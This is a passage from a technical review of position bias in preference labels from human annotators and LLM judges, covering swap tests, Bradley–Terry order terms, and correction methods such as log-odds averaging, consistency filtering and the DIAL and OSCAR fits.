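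Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect a preference at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In one of their datasets, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two wordings of the same request.

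They found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To simulate a realistic labelling budget, they drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Small panels also differ by chance, so the filter may not have caused every flip.

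The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping either half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

In this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by dividing the spread of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the spread in random groups of that person's ratings. A further problem with this measure is that an annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score, so some of what the filter removes may be discernment. Still, the annotators it flags lean towards more permissive ratings, which is a reason to doubt that inconsistency is always neutral noise.

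### How large the order effect is by comparison

The 18.6% can't be compared directly with an order effect because it comes from harm ratings of single prompts, which have no first and second position. The repeat test allows a rough comparison. A person who prefers A with 80% probability would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, which matches the agreement in that test. Adding the b of −0.13 from HelpSteer2-Preference changes the probability of choosing A to 78% when A comes first and 82% when it comes second. If the two responses swap places between the first judgment and the repeat, expected agreement falls from 68.0% to 67.8%.

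So an order effect of this size is very small compared with ordinary human inconsistency, and counting how often people reverse their choices would almost never detect it. Researchers can detect it only by counting how often each slot wins. My best reading of the evidence is an estimate rather than a measured value, because no study here combines chatbot answers, randomised slots, enough human choices and separate results for each slot.

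 Nor do these studies show whether the effect grows with longer answers, tired annotators or tight deadlines.

Annotators work through batches, 30 choices in the CoBBLEr test and 50 in the shopping study, so one item could also affect the choice on the next. An excellent answer could make the next pair look poor, or a run of wins for the left side could prompt someone to pick the right. None of these researchers set out to measure this carry-over. Researchers could test for it by randomising the sequence of items for each person and checking whether choices depend on the previous item.

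Much of this would be cheap to find out. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. If half of those repeats also swapped the two responses, researchers could use the same labels to measure both ordinary inconsistency and the effect of order.

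## LLM judges shown the same pair in both orders

A language model does not remember a comparison from an earlier session, so researchers can show it a pair, swap the two responses and ask again without the first verdict influencing the second. Testing a judge this way is also cheap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 19,500 judgments per judge, which an inexpensive commercial model can produce for less than $7.

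Two 2023 papers found that swapping the order of two answers could change an LLM judge's verdict. One, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for comparing chatbots. The other was *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies that found such changes at rates of 25% to 50%.

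### What the swap test can show

The researcher shows the judge response A in the first slot and response B in the second, then swaps them in a fresh session. The researcher then converts each verdict from a slot to a response. If the judge picks the first slot and then the second, it has chosen A both times. If it picks the first slot both times, it has chosen A once and B once, and the pair counts towards its swap inconsistency.

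A steady preference for one slot is only one possible cause of swap inconsistency. A judge with such a preference might pick the second slot in both orders on many pairs and the first slot in both orders on very few. Random inconsistency splits evenly between the slots. A judge that guesses on every pair, like the coin-flipping worker in the CoBBLEr test, has a swap inconsistency of 50% with no order effect.

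A judge that can declare a tie may do so in one order and name a winner in the other. Without that option, it has to pick a winner even when it finds the responses equally good. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have called a tie.

Some researchers record every inconsistent pair as a tie. *WARP* (2026) does this for a panel of five judges and treats a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias. Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate was 46%. But on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's preference for either slot was within one percentage point of even. The datasets differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but many of the ties in *WARP* could be real ties or unsteady verdicts.

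Dividing the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders by the number on which it picks the second slot in both orders gives an estimate of $e^{2b}$, as it does for human annotators. This still works when the judge can declare ties, because the probability of a tie cancels out of the ratio.

Asking the same question twice without swapping the order of the pair doesn't detect a slot preference, because a judge that always picked the first slot would give the same verdict both times. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness in a model's output. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with reliability above 0.95, but their first-slot win rates were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%.

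### Position terms for three judges

Zhang, Meng and colleagues estimated position terms on SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and asked each judge to answer with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. They showed every pair in both orders and ran the judges at temperature 0.

The published β is half of the position term b, because the paper writes the log-odds of A over B, with A first, as $2\theta + 2\beta$. For GPT-4o-mini, β is −0.57, so b is −1.14. If two summaries are equally good and the judge names a winner, the first one wins with probability σ(−1.14), or 24%. Using β in place of b would give 36%.

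The raw counts in the paper allow a check, using the ratio above:

| Judge | β | b | First slot wins an equal pair | First slot twice | Second slot twice | b from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −3.3 |

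The estimates for GPT-4o-mini agree very closely. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count estimate depends on a single pair, so it is consistent with values from about −2.5 to −5.2. Zhang, Meng and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position. That seems slightly overstated, because chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 38 to 68.

The evidence suggests that a judge's b varies, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4 points away from an even split, which is hard to reconcile with a b of −4.70. GPT-4o-mini favours the second slot on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

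In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, and it favoured the first slot in 97% of its inconsistent pairs. When it judged which of two student essays was better, that share was only 3%. For Ministral-3-3B, the share fell from 89% to 2%. So b depends on the judge, the task and the prompt. If its sign reverses between tasks, applying one task's correction to the other would make the bias worse.

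### Eight judges on nearly identical pairs

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested judges on pairs of responses designed to be close. The two responses in each pair contain the same answer and essentially the same advertisement, and differ only in where the advertisement appears. Eight frontier models answered six questions about each of 1,548 pairs, such as which version reads more naturally and which is better overall, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label.

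Swap inconsistency averaged 31.4%, ranging from 24.4% for Grok-4.1 to about 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures include pairs that a judge called a tie in only one order.

Ai and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties and an order term, which in their notation equals b without conversion. On the question about overall preference, GPT-5.4 had a b of about −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. It was still inconsistent on 13% of labelled pairs and 23% of unlabelled ones, but its inconsistent verdicts did not consistently favour either slot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a b of about −0.8, a clear preference for the second slot, and was inconsistent on 28% of labelled pairs and 33% of unlabelled ones. The judges declared ties on fewer than 5% of pairs for this question, so ties explain little of either judge's inconsistency.

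Human annotators judged the same pairs in randomised order, which gives a measure of order bias that the human studies above lacked. They chose the first version in 51% of the judgments that had a winner. Their fitted b for overall preference was +0.07 with the label and +0.06 without it, neither distinguishable from zero. Six of the eight LLM judges clearly favoured the second version, and Llama-4-Maverick clearly favoured the first.

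Smaller models can do much worse. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues measured swap inconsistency of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Noise alone can't produce that last figure. Suppose a judge ignores order and chooses A, B or a tie with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_T$ each time, independently. Its swap inconsistency is

$$1 - (p_A^2 + p_B^2 + p_T^2)$$

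which is at most two-thirds, reached when all three are equally likely. Anything above 67% therefore requires an effect of order, although it need not favour the same slot on every pair.

### Why close pairs flip and clear ones don't

A fixed shift in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 99%. Here is the b of −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini applied to pairs in which A is better by different amounts, assuming no ties and independent judgments:

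| Reward gap Δ | A wins when first | A wins when second | Swap inconsistency | Swap inconsistency if b were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 76% | 63% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 89% | 53% | 39% |
| 2 | 70% | 96% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 6% | 4% |

At a gap of 1, A is the favourite only when it comes second. At a gap of 4, it wins almost every time in either order. The last column shows that a large share of the inconsistency would occur without any slot preference. A judge's swap inconsistency depends heavily on how close its pairs are, so the 31% from *LLMAdBench* and the 25% to 76% from Feng and colleagues can't be used to rank the judges in one study against those in the other.

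Feng and colleagues varied the closeness directly. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and every judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Swap inconsistency rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat and from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini. All 13 judges did worse on the hard version. This is what the table predicts, but it would also happen with no order effect, since random inconsistency grows as the gap shrinks too. (The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some randomness was present.)

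The hard version resembles reward-model training, where the responses in a pair often come from the same chatbot.

### Do the inconsistent pairs matter for a ranking?

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about swap inconsistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the scores of A and B differ by Δ, the log-probabilities that A wins and that B wins are $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which differ by exactly Δ. Reversing a verdict on a pair with a gap of 0.1 therefore changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1 and is weak evidence of anything, while a reversal on a pair with a gap of 4 is strong evidence of a mistake. A plain inconsistency rate counts both reversals equally, and most of the reversals it counts are on close pairs.

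The test used six small LLM judges and 200 texts from each of two collections that teachers or graders had already evaluated. Each judge compared pairs in both orders, and the researchers fitted a ranking to its verdicts. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept the same winner in only 22% of pairs when the order was reversed, and in nearly all the others it chose whichever text came first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept the same winner in 78% of pairs, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69.

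Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on pairs with a wide gap had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For pairs with a narrow gap the correlation was 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

When I split the published figures by collection, the result for wide gaps holds in both, with a correlation of about 0.8 for the school texts and nearly 1 for the essays. For narrow gaps, the correlation is about zero for the school texts but about 0.8 for the essays, where judges that were more consistent on close pairs also ranked better. With six judges in each collection, neither narrow-gap figure is precise, but the claim that consistency on close pairs is a poor predictor of ranking quality rests mostly on the school texts.

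Showing every pair in both orders also protects the rankings from the slot preference. A judge that always picks the first slot gives each text one win, so the fit treats the pair as a tie. This is a small error for a close pair, such as one with a true gap of 0.1. With only one order per pair, the slot preference would raise the scores of whichever texts came first more often.

A judge shown each pair in both orders still can't separate close responses, which may be its whole task. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar models. They also seem to matter more for a reward model that has to choose among several decent answers from one chatbot, because there are few easy pairs to recover the ranking from. I think their argument is right for a broad ranking of items that differ a lot in quality.

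### Longer lists

A judge can also rank several responses at once. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank the answers that five versions of a chatbot gave to 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times, in a new random order each time, for 15,000 rankings.

Without an order effect, each position would hold the top-ranked answer 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. With this many rankings, chance would move a rate by only about 0.3 points, so the effect is real, though small. If the answers are equally good, the odds between the best and worst positions correspond to a b of about 0.22, close to the value for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SummEval.

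Similar rates across positions don't show that individual rankings are stable, just as a b near zero didn't show stability for GPT-5.4. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between the five rankings for each question, averaged 0.776, so two rankings of the same five answers put about 11% of the pairs in opposite orders. The judge ran at temperature 0, so the reshuffling probably caused much of this disagreement. The 11% is well below the 31% in *LLMAdBench*, but the five chatbots differed in quality, and one had no preference training. One study isn't enough to conclude that ranking lists is safer than comparing pairs.

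### Stronger models and explicit reasoning

Stronger judges tend to be less affected by order, but there are many exceptions. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that small, cheap models generally had the largest slot preferences. But GPT-5.4-mini split its choices between the two slots more evenly than GPT-5.4. On SAGE, Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat in both the easy and hard versions.

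The task can also reverse the order of the frontier models. This table gives the distance between the first slot's share of wins and 50%, in percentage points:

| Judge | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Labelled advertisements (Ai and colleagues) | Unlabelled advertisements (Ai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

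Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have almost no position bias on one task but a clear bias on the other, while GPT-5.4 shows the reverse pattern. It is therefore risky to choose a judge for its good score on a public position-bias test unless that test resembles the intended use.

Newer models are still inconsistent. Of the eight judges that Ai and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 has the most recent technical report, from July 2026. Averaged over the six questions, Kimi-K3 was inconsistent on 24% of labelled pairs and 28% of unlabelled ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

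Judges seem to be more consistent when they write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode off and on, using 1,000 items from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 83% to 91%. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became modestly more consistent at higher reasoning settings. They got a larger gain by having a judge write a single set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair, which cut swap inconsistency by 16%. The *LLMAdBench* prompt told judges not to write step-by-step analysis, so the same models may make fewer errors when allowed to reason first.

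But reasoning might not reduce the slot preference itself. In the Qwen experiment, consistency rose from 76% to 96% on reasoning problems, where accuracy also rose from 77% to 96%. On ordinary chat, where accuracy was already 95%, consistency didn't change. A judge that works out which solution is correct rates the two responses further apart, so the same slot preference b flips fewer verdicts. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would all stay within 5 points of an even split on MT-Bench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Counting how often each slot wins in both orders, with reasoning off and on, would show whether b shrinks or the gap between responses grows.

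## Correcting order effects in AI-generated preference labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotators of RLHF with a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, at less than a tenth of the estimated cost of human labels.

The labelling model reads some instructions, the text and two candidates numbered 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities that its next word would be "1" or "2" and rescale them to sum to one. The result, such as 60% and 40%, is a soft label, which keeps some of the labelling model's uncertainty, whereas a hard label records only the winner. The reward model learns to reproduce the soft labels.

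Lee and colleagues tested three PaLM 2 models for order effects by showing them pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for PaLM 2 S and 56% for the smallest, PaLM 2 XS. In those pairs, L chose the first position 94% of the time, while S and XS chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the preference probabilities. People liked the summaries from a chatbot trained on the resulting labels as much as those from one trained on human labels, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

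Order also changes how accurate the labels are. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on response pairs from three datasets that people had already labelled. The models agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-70B on Reddit summaries, where agreement rose from 27.5% to 93.8%.

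Those averages combine changes in opposite directions. When the response people preferred moved from first to second place, agreement rose from 57% to 76% on summaries and from 66% to 70% on helpfulness, but fell from 68% to 59% on harmlessness. This is probably because the harmlessness prompt asked for the more harmful response, so the correct pick was in the opposite slot from the response people preferred. If so, all three datasets show a bias towards the second slot, and agreement rises from 61% to 72% when the correct pick moves to second place.

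### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

Suppose response A is better than B by a reward gap Δ of 1, and the judge has a position term b of 2. Without the order effect, A would win 73% of the time. When A comes first, its log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3 and it wins 95% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1 and it wins 27% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives

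$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(3)+\sigma(-1)\big] = 0.61, \qquad \log\frac{0.61}{0.39} = 0.45$$

A reward model that reproduces this label learns a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. The two errors don't cancel because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Putting A first adds 22 percentage points to its 73%, but putting it second takes away 46.

Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem:

$$\tfrac12\big[(\Delta+b)+(\Delta-b)\big] = \Delta$$

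In the example, the average of 3 and −1 is exactly 1, because the position term cancels whatever its size. A pipeline like the one in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* already computes the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", and the log-odds are the first minus the second. Switching to an average of log-odds therefore requires no extra calls to the model.

However, averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities a lot of weight. If a judge gives A 99.9% in one order and 30% in the other, the averaged log-odds correspond to 95%. If the judge was overconfident and the 99.9% should have been 95%, the result falls to 74%, whereas a direct average of the two probabilities falls only from 65% to 63%. A judge that writes out its reasoning first may be especially prone to such overconfidence, because the probability it then gives to "1" depends on the one explanation it happened to write.

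Some pipelines average scores instead. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese preference dataset of about 262,000 samples by having GPT-4 score both responses in a pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It repeated each comparison with the responses swapped and averaged the scores. If each position adds a fixed number of points to the response shown there, averaging removes the bias from the score difference exactly, as it does with log-odds, unless the scores hit the top of the scale.

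### How much of the gap survives

Cai and colleagues prove that, under this model, the average of the probabilities from the two orders is above one half exactly when A has the higher reward, but always closer to one half than it should be. When b is 2, true reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are estimated as 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83.

These shrunken gaps are no longer additive. If the judge's underlying rewards put A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 2, the averaged labels give gaps of 0.45 and 1.05, which sum to 1.50. Comparing A directly with C gives 1.83. No set of Bradley–Terry scores matches all three figures, even though the underlying rewards fit the model exactly.

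For close pairs the shrinkage has a simple form, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive. Let D be the first slot's win rate minus the second slot's when the responses are equally good. Near equality, averaging multiplies the gap by

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

When b is 2, the first slot wins 88% of equal pairs and the second wins 12%. The difference, D, is 0.76, and a small gap shrinks to only 42% of its true size. Wide gaps instead shrink by a roughly fixed amount, at most about 1.3 when b is 2.

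For a small b, averaging loses about b²/4 of the gap, so halving b cuts the loss to a quarter. Averaging therefore works well enough for many judges but very poorly for a few. With the position terms measured on SummEval in the previous section, it would preserve 99% of a small gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 73% for GPT-4o-mini and only 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Choosing the order once at random

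Choosing the order of the responses at random and asking the judge only once takes less computation. In the example, A then wins 95% of the time in half the cases and 27% in the other half, or 61% overall, which is the same as the averaged probability.

The fitted reward is also the same. If the label $y$ is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, and the reward model predicts a gap of $s$, the training loss is

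$$-\,y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\sigma(-s)$$

The label enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the average loss depends only on the average label. Randomizing the order stops the reward model from favouring the chatbot whose responses came first more often, but it shrinks the gaps exactly as much as averaging does.

A single verdict in a random order is noisier than the average of one verdict from each order. In this example, the variances are 0.24 and 0.06. Averaging two verdicts, each in a random order, would only halve the variance to 0.12. However, asking once per pair covers twice as many pairs for the same money.

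### Keeping only the pairs where both orders agree

Consistency filtering discards a pair if the judge's choice changes when the responses swap places. If the two verdicts are independent draws, the odds that a surviving pair has A as its winner are

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta+b)\,\sigma(\Delta-b)}{\sigma(-\Delta-b)\,\sigma(-\Delta+b)} = e^{\Delta+b}\,e^{\Delta-b} = e^{2\Delta}$$

The log-odds are 2Δ whatever the value of b. In the example, A wins 88% of the surviving labels, although it would win only 73% of single votes without an order effect. Requiring two votes to agree doubles the log-odds, even when b is zero.

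Filtering doubles every reward gap, so the surviving labels still obey the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and dividing the fitted scores by two recovers the true rewards. Averaged probabilities can't be corrected this simply.

The cost is in the pairs that disappear. This table shows the share that survives:

| Reward gap Δ | Kept when b = 2 | Kept when b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 61% |
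| 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% |

Suppose a dataset starts with equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0, 1 and 3. After filtering with b at 2, pairs with a gap of 3 make up 59% of the labels and pairs with a gap of 0 only 17%. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, because the surviving close pairs still have the right proportions of wins. But a real reward model has limited data and best fits the most common kinds of pairs, and filtering leaves it with few examples of the close comparisons it will later have to make.

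A reward model also learns from close pairs which features to ignore. If a long answer and a short one are equally good, evenly split labels are evidence that the extra length didn't make the answer better. Filtering removes most of that evidence.

Recording inconsistent pairs as ties keeps them in the dataset, but brings back the shrinkage. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for A's chances of winning in the two orders. If a tie counts as half a win, the average label is

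$$p_1p_2 + \tfrac12\big[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\big] = \tfrac12(p_1+p_2)$$

This is the averaged probability again, with its gap of 0.45.

### Judges that always give the same verdict

The results so far assume that the judge's verdicts vary at random. Many pipelines remove that randomness by running the judge at temperature 0. A fully deterministic judge chooses A whenever A's log-odds are above zero. With b at 2, it therefore chooses whichever response comes first if the two are less than 2 apart, and the better response in both orders if they are further apart.

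| Correction (b = 2) | Random verdicts, Δ = 1 | Deterministic, Δ = 1 | Deterministic, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | Gap of 0.45 | Coin flip | A always wins |
| Average the two verdicts | Gap of 0.45 | Tie | A always wins |
| Keep agreeing pairs | Gap of 2 | Pair discarded | A always wins |
| Average the log-odds | Gap of 1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |

With hard verdicts, every gap below 2 looks like a tie and every gap above 2 looks like a certainty. The filter removes all pairs with gaps of 0 or 1 and keeps all pairs with a gap of 3, and the 2Δ rule no longer holds. The remaining labels are all correct, so an accuracy check would give a perfect score even though the filter had removed every difficult pair.

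A label of "A always wins" also sets no upper limit on A's lead. If nothing in the data contradicts the label, a Bradley–Terry fit keeps widening the gap between the scores, and its final size depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores.

Only the method in the last row of the table still gives the right answer, and it requires the judge's probabilities, because a single hard verdict in each order gives no finite log-odds to average. If a model provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the developer would have to estimate them by sampling each order many times. This takes a lot of compute for lopsided pairs, where the losing response may never win.

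### Estimating the position term along with the scores

Another approach keeps the verdicts unchanged and adds the judge's slot preference, b, to the model. The fit estimates b and the scores together, and the developer keeps only the scores. Two papers from September 2026 develop this approach for panels of LLM judges that compare chatbots.

In DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, each judge has its own score for every chatbot and its own order bias b. The bias is easy to estimate when the judge has compared a pair in both orders, because the two log-odds, Δ + b and Δ − b, differ by 2b whatever Δ is.

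Swapped pairs are not strictly necessary for estimating b. The reward differences around a closed loop of comparisons sum to zero, so any remainder must come from order. Cai and colleagues prove that b can be estimated if the order terms in at least one loop don't cancel. In a loop of three they never cancel, because three terms that are each +b or −b cannot sum to zero. Under this model, we can therefore estimate b once a judge has compared three responses with each other, even if it saw every pair in only one order.

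But estimating b from loops alone is risky, because the fit then treats every departure from the Bradley–Terry model as an order effect. For Xing's three responses from earlier, limited attention gave log-odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. If the judge always saw A before the other two and B before C, a fit with a position term matches all three figures exactly by setting b to 5ε. It then makes B and C equal and puts A 4ε below them. The best response ends up last, even though there was no order effect to correct. Judging even one of the pairs many times in both orders would have shown that b was zero.

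Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, which can't form a loop of comparisons. Correcting order effects in these datasets therefore requires swapped pairs or some other source of information.

Correcting order effects also requires knowing the order in which the judge saw the responses. Liu and colleagues warn that relabelling the winner as the first response erases the record of which slot each response occupied. The usual "chosen" and "rejected" format does this, so nobody can estimate b from a dataset kept only in that format.

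#### What the corrected fits gain

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and two other benchmarks. They took five order-sensitive judges, kept all but 5% of the comparisons in one order, and checked how well the resulting scores predicted human votes not used in the fit. Predictions from a fit that ignored order became markedly worse, while DIAL's stayed stable on all three benchmarks. DIAL also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that answered purely by position.

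Removing the order effect recovers the AI judges' preferences, which may still differ from people's. DIAL therefore extracts the preferences that the judges share and calibrates them with a small number of human comparisons. With 20 chatbots, the simplest version estimates one number from the human labels instead of 19. If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, this makes the error from limited human data about 19 times smaller. If they don't, more human labels can't remove the mismatch, so DIAL also has an adaptive version that relies more on the human labels when they disagree with the judges.

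OSCAR, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a sensitivity for each judge, which measures how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts:

$$\text{log-odds of first over second} = \gamma\,(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + b + \text{(length and family terms)}$$

Here γ is the judge's sensitivity and $s$ is a chatbot's score. The family term captures a judge's preference for responses from its own model family, and the next section covers the length term. Sensitivity matters because some ranking methods give less weight to judges that seem insensitive. A judge with a strong slot preference can seem insensitive even when it responds well to quality, because leaving b out of the model multiplies its apparent γ by about 1 − D², the same factor as before.

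Liu and colleagues checked this prediction by estimating position terms on one set of questions and sensitivities on another. Across 15 judges, the predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a log scale. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included its position term.

Swap-averaging did not fully fix the problem. With it, Llama-4-Scout retained only 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, while the median judge retained 93%. The choice between swap-averaging and position adjustment therefore matters mainly for judges that strongly prefer one slot.

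Adjusting for order does not work for some judges. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first slot in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity in the same test was zero even after the adjustment. When a judge picks the same slot nearly every time, its verdicts contain very little information about quality to recover.

Adding the position term b cut the error in predicting new verdicts (measured by log loss) by 14% to 23% across four datasets with 65,208 judgments. Most of that reduction probably doesn't come from better scores, because the predictions include b and so improve whenever slot helps to predict the judge's choice. Predicting human votes is a better test of the scores, and on that test the error fell by only 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604. The adjustment corrected one mistake on MT-Bench, where the fit without it ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4. The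 adjusted ranking of six chatbots matched the human ranking exactly.

Slot is unusually easy to adjust for because a researcher can change it without changing either response, which isn't possible with a response's model family. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each supplying one chatbot and one judge. If the chatbots are equally good and the judges are neutral, both judges choose each chatbot half the time. The same happens if one chatbot is better but the judges' family preferences exactly offset its lead. Collecting more verdicts from these judges can't distinguish the two explanations, though adding a judge from a third family could.

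Both methods score whole chatbots, but the position term could also be used in reward-model training. The predicted log-odds of the judge preferring the first response would be its reward minus the second's, plus the position term b, which all pairs from the same judge share. The developer would discard b after training. Randomising the order would help separate b from the rewards, since position would then be unrelated to the text. A network that could memorise individual pairs might still absorb some of the order effect into its rewards, which is a reason to also include swapped pairs.

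### When the order effect differs between pairs

DIAL and OSCAR give each judge a single b, which may be too simple. A positive b favors the first slot, so a deterministic judge with the same positive b for every pair can never choose the second slot in both orders. But PaLM 2 L chose the second slot in both orders in 6% of its inconsistent pairs.

Suppose the order effect b is 2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half. If the judge compares every pair in both orders, the best single estimate of b is zero. The judge then appears to have no slot preference, and the corrected fit is the same as plain averaging, so a true gap of 1 still shrinks to 0.45. An estimate near zero therefore doesn't show that averaging is harmless. Order effects that cancel like this could explain GPT-5.4's inconsistent verdicts in the advertisement study, although unsteadiness alone could too.

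If the judge sees each pair in only one order, the error can also favour particular responses. Setting b to zero in the fit leaves the full 2 unexplained on half the pairs, and part of it ends up in the scores. A separate b for each task would help where order effects differ by task, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini. Cai and colleagues leave richer models of position to future work.

Corrections made within a pair don't require b to be the same for every pair. Averaging the log-odds gives Δ even if b is 2 for one pair and −5 for the next. Filtering gives 2Δ, again assuming the verdicts are independent.

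All of these methods also have a more basic limitation. Any two log-odds can be written as Δ + b and Δ − b, so judging a pair in both orders can never show that the formula is wrong. Suppose B contains a factual error and the judge notices errors only in the response it reads last. The log-odds in A's favour are 3 with B second and 0 with B first. Averaging gives 1.5, but a judge that always noticed the error would give 3. Here order changed how well the judge read the responses, so there is no particular reason to treat the average as the true reward gap.

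### Corrections that turn real differences into ties

Developers can also tell a judge to ignore a source of bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that this can make a judge miss real differences. They studied citations and source labels, which can make an answer look better supported than it is. They did not study response order, but their finding is still relevant because several order corrections also produce ties.

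The main test used 100 pairs of answers to multi-step reasoning questions. Both answers in each pair reached the right conclusion, but one gave the complete chain of evidence in plain text, while the other included citations but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs, so most of the quality gaps were real, though moderate.

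The judges then compared the answers under five prompts of increasing strictness. Under the first, they only had to choose the better answer. Under the fourth, they had to put correctness first, and under the fifth, they had to declare a tie unless the answers differed substantively.

| Judge | Better answer chosen, fourth prompt | Better answer chosen, fifth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 11% |
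| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 79.0% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 fell to 2% with the fifth prompt. Almost all the lost wins became ties rather than wins for the answer with citations. Zhao and colleagues regard the fifth prompt as a stress test, so the fourth is the more realistic warning. With the fourth prompt, Claude declared a tie at least once on 42% of the pairs, whereas people saw ties in 9%.

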